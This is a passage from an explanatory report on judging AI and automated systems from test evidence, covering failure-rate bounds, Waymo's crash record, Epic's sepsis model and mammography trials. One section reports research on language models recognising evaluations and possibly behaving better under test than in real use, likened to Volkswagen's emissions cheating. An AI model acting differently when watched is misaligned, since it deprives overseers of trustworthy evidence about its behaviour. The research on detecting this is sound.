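After 3,000 clean conversations, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.1%. Over a million conversations, that would mean about 1,000 wrong refunds, worth up to €150,000 at the assistant's limit of €150 each. To lower this upper bound to 100 wrong refunds per million conversations, the retailer would need 30,000 clean conversations.

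This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be much lower. The result means that an assistant with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass such a test only about one time in twenty, not that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. The one-in-twenty figure no longer applies if the retailer keeps testing until it gets a clean result. With ten separate attempts, the same assistant would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A regulator who sees only the successful test cannot interpret it without knowing how many others the retailer ran.

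Now suppose the 3,000 conversations include two wrong refunds. The best single estimate of the failure rate is 2/3,000, or about 0.07%. To find the upper limit, the retailer looks for the rate at which two or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. If λ stands for *np*, the number of failures to expect, the condition is approximately

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.05.

The three terms in the bracket cover zero, one and two failures. The solution is λ ≈ 6.3, so the upper limit is 6.3/3,000, or 0.21%. The two failures roughly double the number of wrong refunds the retailer must allow for, to 2,100 in a million. To claim a rate below 0.1% with two failures, the retailer would have needed 6,300 conversations.

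If the retailer's engineers fix the cause of both failures, the retailer needs a new test, with conversations that the engineers did not use while making the repair. Removing the two failures from the original count is not enough, because the fix also changes the system, and the 2,998 successful conversations no longer show exactly how it behaves.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the retailer's staff write 100 complaints and reword each one 30 times, they have 3,000 conversations but perhaps little more information than 100 would give. In the worst case the upper limit is 3/100, or 3%.

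The test conversations must also resemble a random sample of real ones. Staff who invent complaints may write more clearly than customers, and they may not think of the tricks that fraudsters use. The retailer can draw its tests at random from recent conversations, but even tests that seem realistic often differ from how customers later use the system.

Finally, the system and its use must stay the same. The software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini states this assumption for cars, including their surroundings and the pattern of driving, in an exchange reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The refund assistant can change without any action by the retailer, because the model developer may update the underlying model. The old test result then supports a claim about the new version only if the retailer has reason to think the two versions behave alike.

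### Driving 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by that rate. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

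Even that would show only that the cars were probably no more deadly than human drivers. If their true fatality rate matched the human one, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. Less serious harm is much easier to measure. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

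Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before companies sold them. They recommended new testing methods, and regulation that could adapt as evidence accumulated. A decade later, one company's cars have driven almost 275 million miles without a human driver, mostly as taxis.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its published record covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat up to the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

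The main claim is that Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. The published reduction is 94.82% before rounding, so human drivers would have had 55 ÷ 0.9482 = 58 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had 58 − 55 = 3. The percentages for individual cities imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. The same calculation works for the other outcomes.

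| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The ranges show how far chance alone could have moved each result. For example, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over this distance, which is 99% to 85% below the human figure of 58. The ranges don't account for uncertainty in the human figure. Waymo publishes its own 95% intervals, using standard methods for counts of rare events.

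Three crashes are too few to estimate the size of the reduction precisely. But if Waymo's cars were as dangerous as the benchmark drivers, 58 crashes would be expected, and a count as low as three would be almost impossible by chance. The evidence for a large reduction is therefore strong, provided that the benchmark is roughly right.

The headline percentage can also change because the count is so small. In its previous update, Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction and 47 fewer serious crashes over 220 million miles, which again implies three crashes, against an expected 50. The reduction rose to 95% because the cars drove about 50 million more miles with no further serious crash recorded. The count may still grow, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify serious injuries and marks a case "unknown" until it obtains the report. A fourth crash would lower the reduction to 93%.

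Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta because it had none in either city, but the evidence is much stronger for Los Angeles. Under the bound for a clean test, the 67.1 million miles driven there are compatible with a rate of up to 0.04 serious crashes per million miles, well below the human figure of 0.15. The 8.6 million miles driven in Atlanta are compatible with a rate of up to 0.35, which is above the human figure of 0.22, so the result there does not yet rule out driving no better than average on serious crashes.

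### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates its benchmark, the human crash rate, from police records and official estimates of the distance people drive. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. The benchmark for serious crashes is almost four times as high in San Francisco (0.39 per million miles) as in Phoenix (0.10).

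Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed cars. A taxi company records every crash that involves one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with the number of crashed cars per mile among human drivers. Police-reported crashes in the United States involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing the company's record with crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

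Human drivers also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment is open to dispute because the unreported share may vary between cities. Without it, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the estimated reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment to the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

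In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used a different method. They read the accounts of crashes that companies had filed with the US regulator between 2021 and 2024, and discarded the 78% of crashes that seemed too minor for a reasonable person to have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

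The two methods produce very different human benchmarks. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. The IIHS study covered earlier years and the whole urban area, including Oakland, and it did not add unreported crashes. Its figures imply that Waymo has 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, compared with 90% under Waymo's method. Waymo performs much better than human drivers under both methods, but a forum that needed a precise figure would have to decide which benchmark was fairer.

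### What critics say the record leaves out

In January 2026, the transport writer David Zipper gathered researchers' doubts about these results in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. One of them, the engineering professor Henry Liu, objected that Waymo controls what it releases and that outsiders lack the raw data. A reply in The Argument, *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, pointed out that anyone can download a list of the crashes and check how the company classified them. Reporters at the newsletter Understanding AI do this, and their article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. It concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

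Liu's objection applies much more strongly to other companies. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes but not mileage. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage, so each company can decide whether outsiders can judge its record. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company, and that Waymo supports fuller reporting.

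Another weakness of the crash reports is that the companies write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify the written accounts of crashes involving several companies' driverless cars. Separate data on where the vehicles touched showed 26 crashes in which the driverless car had struck the other party. The model recognised only 7 of them from the text, even though Jang had instructed it to consider only the points of contact. Outsiders who rely on the written accounts may adopt the company's view of events in the same way.

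Driverless taxis often travel with nobody inside, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that crashes of human-driven vehicles were more likely to involve an injury than crashes of driverless ones, and that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Injury figures therefore exaggerate how much better the driverless cars drive. Empty cars cannot explain the whole result, though, because airbags can deploy in an empty car and airbag crashes are also down by 82%.

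Waymo's cars can ask people in a control centre for help. The engineer Missy Cummings argues, in Zipper's article, that a safety claim should describe this help. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance followed industry best practice. The crash rate is still a valid measure of the cars and staff together. But if Waymo gave each employee many more cars to assist, the earlier crash rate would be weaker evidence of how safe the service is.

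**Software updates.** Waymo's published record combines results from many versions of its software. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a new version may be worse. Waymo answers that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that it tests every new version before release. The argument about too little data is less persuasive now that its cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without a serious crash, or less than four weeks of driving, would show that a new version did better. Results for each major version would also help reveal faults such as the one behind Waymo's recall over stopped school buses. But Waymo could collect this evidence only after putting the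 new version on public roads.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a queue of vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at a red light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then hit and killed the rider. The researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that this rate was worse than the American average of one death every 80 million miles.

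The Argument objects that this compares crashes per car with deaths per mile for all cars together. It calculates that human-driven cars are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles. Waymo's had been involved in one every 64 million, but this comparison is weak evidence because Waymo's figure rests on only two crashes. The upper limit for two events is 6.3 in 127 million miles, or one every 20 million, which is almost three times the human rate. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman thinks a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

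The evidence about deaths is therefore indirect. If a car has far fewer crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, it will probably have fewer fatal ones too. That inference would fail if the software had a rare fault that killed people without causing many lesser crashes. Crash counts cannot yet rule out such a fault, so a regulator would need other evidence.

### Which driver should set the standard?

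The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that doing better than this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo once emphasised a similar point in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), which rejected comparisons with drivers at their worst and looked for a benchmark based on someone who drives safely. In simulations, the company still compares its cars with an alert, sober driver. It cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

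Critics in New York proposed comparing robotaxis with professional drivers instead, since robotaxis would mainly replace them. In July 2026 a research programme at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail fleet. Nessen (2026) reported in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* that the comparison used 16 serious crashes in New York and Waymo's three elsewhere. One of the three was the crash in which the Tesla hit the queue. Given chance variation in Waymo's count alone, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4.

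The researchers retracted the safety analysis within weeks because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's early record encouraging, but still recommends that the city require a comparison with professional drivers. That is a reasonable request for a city deciding whether to replace those drivers. But it might not set a stricter standard, since City Journal cites research in which Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly higher crash rates than other drivers.

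A forum should also judge each company separately, because a favourable average for "driverless cars" can hide differences between companies. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), compared driverless cars with Uber drivers in San Francisco. It found that Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, while those of its rival Cruise crashed significantly more often.

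Other critics compare robotaxis with public transport, which Streetsblog NYC (2026) argues is much safer than any car. It also argues that robotaxis add traffic by driving around empty. At Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced to increase the number of such crashes. But a robotaxi trip taken instead of a bus ride replaces hardly any driving, so almost all of its risk is extra. A crash rate per mile doesn't show which trips robotaxis replaced, which a city planning its transport would want to know.

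### What an acceptable failure rate has to specify

The invented retailer faces the same choices when it decides how many mistakes to accept, and it first needs a comparison. If its assistant replaces staff, the retailer should test both on the same kinds of claim. If it replaces an older assistant, the natural comparison is with the old version. For customers who write at night, the comparison may be with no answer until morning. The retailer should choose its comparison before it sees the results, so that it cannot pick the most flattering one.

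A comparison can require a large test. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 valid claims, a rate of 2%, and experienced staff are known to wrongly refuse 3%. The 95% range for the assistant runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which includes 3%, so the retailer cannot yet say that the assistant does better than the staff. If the assistant wrongly refused 80 of 4,000 valid claims, the rate would be the same but the range would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.5%, and the retailer could say that the assistant does better.

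The retailer also needs a severity scale. A wrong refund of €10 costs little, while showing a customer a stranger's address could put someone in danger. One error rate for both would mostly measure the small mistakes, because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) sorted collisions into four classes of severity, from S0 to S3, and explained that 6.1 million miles of driving were enough to reveal moderate or large differences only in the two mildest classes.

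For the worst outcomes, testing may be impractical. To show that its assistant discloses a stranger's order less than once in a million conversations, the retailer would need 3 million tests without a disclosure. It would do better to use ordinary program code, as it does for refunds above €150, to give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's orders. The retailer can then use its tests for mistakes that code cannot prevent.

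Finally, an acceptable average can hide a group that fares badly. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars collided with cyclists 1.19 times as often as human-driven cars did, even though their overall crash rate was 68% lower. The cyclist figure rested on only three crashes, and its 95% range of 0.38 to 3.69 was too wide to show whether Waymo's cars were more or less dangerous to cyclists. In Waymo's much larger record to June 2026, the cars had 9 crashes that injured cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. The additional miles could answer the question only because someone had counted cyclists separately.

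The retailer has to do the same for customers who write in a second language. If 300 of its 3,000 clean test conversations come from them, the upper limit for them is 3/300, or 1%, ten times the limit for customers as a whole. To make the same claim for this group, the retailer would need 3,000 clean conversations from them alone.

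## Why do systems that pass their tests still fail in use?

An organisation can test an AI system thousands of times and count the failures correctly, yet the system may still fail in use. The people or conditions may differ from those in the test. The test may measure something that matters little to the people affected. The system may behave differently under test, sometimes because its maker designed it to. Somebody may also change the system after testing.

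### A sepsis model in unfamiliar hospitals

About a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives, but the symptoms are vague. More than half of US hospitals use medical records software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

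Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUC was only 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

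In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed part of the gap in accuracy to a disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a doctor intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and left out scores that came after a doctor had already acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

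The model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports this from a later study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Very sick patients may have symptoms that look like sepsis but have another cause. Across the independent studies that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites, the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures where in that range its own result would fall.

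Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it had begun work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared. The new version, released in 2022, used an international consensus definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

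The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still cannot copy each other's settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alerts at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set them at 37. At Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. Even with the right setting, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The results also leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

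The remedy for this kind of failure is validation by outsiders, followed by a check at each place that plans to use the system. The Michigan researchers could do this because their hospital held both the model's scores and the patients' records. Outsiders without that access would have to rely on the developer. Validation also takes time, and hospitals had used the model for about three years before the Michigan results appeared.

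Testing a system that staff already use can also make it look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and researchers then count those orders as evidence that the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small in their study. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the system silently first, so that it scores real patients but nobody sees the results.

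*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London. The researchers had set the system's threshold for recalling women for further tests using images from 2016. On live images in 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other service, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The system still ranked images as accurately as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new images.

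After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The mistake led to no unnecessary tests, because the radiologists never saw the system's results. Staff must still do all their usual work during a silent trial, and the trial cannot show how they would react to the system's advice.

### Accurate predictions that do not help patients

A second Michigan study of Epic's original model, covering 77,000 adults, found that the model's accuracy depended on when the researchers measured it (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above other patients 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered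 a blood culture.

Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect an infection, so the model was probably picking up their suspicions from the records. A prediction made after that point can be accurate but tell the doctor nothing useful. The 87% was measured correctly, but the 53% was the relevant figure for a hospital that wanted an early warning.

Breast screening is a more hopeful case, because researchers went on to measure what happened to women. Developers can test a mammography system cheaply on stored images whose outcomes they already know. *ESR Essentials* reports one such test, in which a system outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It also describes a review of 16 studies in which AI had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.81 for radiologists reading mammograms in an experiment. But AI performed about the same as radiologists when the reviewers compared it with decisions made during ordinary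 screening, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the experimental setting.

A system may outperform people when tested alone but give them little or no benefit when they use it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. The model alone scored 92%. Doctors who could use it scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, and this two-point difference could easily be due to chance.

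The Swedish MASAI trial tested an AI mammography system together with the radiologists who used it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

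| Outcome | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings. The increases in the detection rate and in the share of cancers found were both statistically significant. Sánchez notes that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had narrowly missed significance for detection, so a smaller trial might have left the question open.

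The final analysis was mainly meant to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. If AI had led radiologists to miss dangerous cancers, more interval cancers should have appeared. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse than standard screening if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result just met that condition. This is good evidence that AI did not do much worse on interval cancers, but not that it did better.

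The results also don't show how much women gained from the extra detection. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught. Others may have been cases of overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm and were treated needlessly. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

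Still, this is far better evidence than a score on stored images. A hospital can point to a fair comparison in which screening found more cancers, caused no more false alarms and took less of radiologists' time. The trial involved more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the final results. A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so the results would not justify letting the software clear women on its own.

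### Software that behaves differently under test

American regulators test cars for emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car run in place. Volkswagen's engineers designed software that recognised this test. As Automotive Fleet explains, the car then switched to a mode that met the US limits. On the road it used a different mode and at times emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the criminal complaint.

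Repeating the same test would only have produced more reassuring results. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by comparing emissions in tests with emissions in ordinary driving. Volkswagen first denied using software to cheat the tests, then admitted it in September 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the cheating involved nearly 600,000 vehicles in the United States, and that Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties and faced total costs of about $21 billion. According to the US Justice Department, the company's three criminal convictions included one for obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. The plea agreement placed Volkswagen under an independent monitor for at least three years.

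A language model may behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed it to. Test questions often differ from real requests in style and purpose, and a model can learn to respond to the difference. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*, a term that does not imply the model is conscious.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They compiled 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Google's models, for example, improved from 0.76 to 0.87. A 2025 study that Li and colleagues cite reported 0.83 for the best of nine models, although it used different conversations.

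These figures show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked directly, but not how often they do so unprompted or whether their behaviour changes as a result. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 14% of samples. Apollo found no consistent link between this awareness and deception within individual test scenarios, but it could not rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in its tests than in real use.

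Li and colleagues cite stronger evidence from several experiments. Researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test, which changed how models behaved on safety tests. Recognising a test can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but nobody has a general estimate of how large this effect is in ordinary products.

Evaluators can look for remarks such as "this is probably a test" in a model's reasoning, but their absence proves little. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models. In every model, some of that activity differed measurably between test questions and real requests, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that it had recognised the test. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model called Beam mentioned being tested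 about as often in live use as in safety tests, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report warns, however, that Beam may also recognise tests without mentioning them.

Some evaluators have responded by withholding their conclusions. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining that it did not publish the full results of one group of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often indicated that it recognised the scenarios. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess another advanced model for a similar reason. This leaves the forum without evidence it wanted, but it is better than presenting good behaviour in an obvious test as proof of good behaviour elsewhere. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a framework for narrowing safety claims when researchers have documented that a system behaves differently in tests and in use.

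One remedy suggested by the Volkswagen case is to make the test resemble ordinary use and then compare behaviour in the two. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays earlier real conversations with a new model before release. OpenAI recorded predictions in advance of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour after release. The rates of 13 kinds then changed by at least half, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of them, compared with 7 for predictions based on deliberately difficult questions. The model also showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real ones.

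This approach needs past conversations, which a company releasing its first product does not have. A company that does have them must protect the privacy of the people who wrote them. The approach can miss behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, and it cannot show how users would have replied to the new model's answers. A company should therefore repeat the comparison with live conversations after release, much as the West Virginia researchers tested cars on the road.

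### Updates after the test

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial product. Because the trial took almost five years, that version was no longer the newest when the final results appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions gave that score to almost the same share of interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%.

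Version 2.1 therefore looks better, and under the trial's rules it would send more of these cancers to two radiologists. But the trial's figures for workload and interval cancers are for version 1.7. A hospital that installs version 2.1 can cite the trial as a reason to expect similar results, but it has to check whether it gets them.

Companies that build products on someone else's language model face the same problem more often. A supplier may improve a model's average performance while making it worse at a task that matters to one customer. A product can also get worse without an update, as happened when the London sites received images unlike those from 2016. In a consultation that closed on 1 December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers of AI medical devices how to monitor the devices in use and what should trigger a reassessment. Yoo and Bailey, in *FDA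 Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, explain that the agency's earlier draft guidance expected manufacturers to look actively for changes in performance.

Monitoring can reveal some problems much sooner than others. In the London trial, the researchers noticed the excessive recall rate within about two weeks, because the system produced a recall decision for every woman. Missed cancers are much harder to monitor, because only 73 of the 9,266 women had a cancer that screening detected, and a missed cancer may not be found for years. Kelly and colleagues also found that results varied considerably from week to week, which makes a gradual decline hard to distinguish from chance. An organisation should therefore monitor both an early signal, such as the recall rate, and the outcome it cares about, even if that outcome takes much longer to measure.

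### Releasing the refund assistant in stages

The invented retailer could apply all of these remedies through a staged release, in which more customers use the assistant only after it has performed well with fewer. It would first test the assistant on past refund conversations, with names and addresses removed. Then, for several weeks, the assistant would draft a decision on each live claim while staff settled the claim without seeing the draft. This would show how the assistant handles the retailer's own customers and products, which the model developer's tests did not cover. Staff would spend as much time on claims during those weeks as they would without the assistant.

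A silent trial cannot show how customers respond to the assistant. In the next stage, the retailer might let it deal directly with 2% of customers, chosen at random, while staff handle the rest. Choosing at random makes the two groups comparable, as in the Swedish trial. If customers chose for themselves, the most confident ones might pick the assistant and make it look better than it is.

The retailer also has to measure the right outcome. Tracking how many customers with valid claims receive their money, and how long it takes, is better than counting conversations that end without a complaint, because the second method would count a customer who gives up on a valid claim as a success. To track this, staff would have to re-examine a random sample of claims from both groups, including refusals that nobody challenged. They should take extra cases from customers who write in a second language.

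If the results are good, the retailer could extend the assistant to 20% of customers and later to everyone. Each stage limits how many people an unexpected fault can harm. But a stage with few customers may miss rare faults, and one that ends in November will miss the returns that follow Christmas. Fraudsters may not bother to learn the assistant's weaknesses until it handles enough refunds. The retailer therefore has to keep checking the assistant after the last stage.

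Before release, the retailer should decide which result would make it withdraw the assistant. Otherwise, managers who have already cut staff costs may keep finding reasons to wait for another week of data. Suppose the retailer accepts wrong decisions in 2% of claims, and staff re-examine 500 random claims each week. At that error rate, they should find about 10 errors a week. If the retailer withdraws the assistant whenever they find 18 or more, chance alone would cause a withdrawal in about one week in 75. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the retailer would have about a 70% chance of withdrawing the assistant in the first week and about a 90% chance within two weeks.

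A lower trigger would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. With a trigger of 15 errors, the retailer would detect the doubled rate in the first week about 90% of the time, but would withdraw an acceptable assistant in about one week in 12. The choice depends on whether a few days of extra errors would do more harm than an unnecessary return to manual refunds. For very serious errors, such as showing a customer a stranger's order, a single case should be enough to withdraw the assistant.

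The retailer should treat a new version of the underlying model as a new system and begin again with replayed conversations and a silent trial. It will need notice from the model developer, which the two companies should agree on in advance. The retailer could also send the same 200 test conversations to the assistant every day. A sudden change in the share that end in a refund would suggest that the model had changed. But a fixed set of conversations can miss changes that affect other kinds of claim, and if engineers keep adjusting the assistant to do well on those 200, the results will no longer reflect how it behaves with customers.

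The retailer can withdraw the assistant only if it has something to return to. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study could not run both sepsis models silently side by side, because they depended on the alerts for patient care. Staff may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. Their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, then fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in colonoscopies done without AI. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the decline. Even so, the retailer would be wise to let experienced staff keep handling a small share of refunds, which would also give it a current human error rate to compare with the assistant's.

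## What must be written down before release, and who signs for it?

Before the invented retailer lets its assistant serve even 2% of customers, somebody has to decide that the results so far are good enough. That person needs a document that sets out what the retailer claims about the assistant and why it believes it. If the assistant later harms a customer, a court or regulator will want to know what the retailer knew on the day of release and who agreed to go ahead.

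### From describing parts to stating claims

An engineer who doubts a bridge's design can redo the calculations in its file. A similar file for the invented retailer's assistant would name the underlying model, reproduce the instructions the retailer's engineers wrote and describe the connection to the payment system. A reader could not learn from that file how often the assistant refuses a valid claim.

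The organisation therefore has to document what a reader cannot work out from a learned system's parts. It should state what it claims the system does and for which use, how it tested this, which failures it knows about and where it has no evidence. It must still describe the parts, so that a reader can tell which version the test results apply to.

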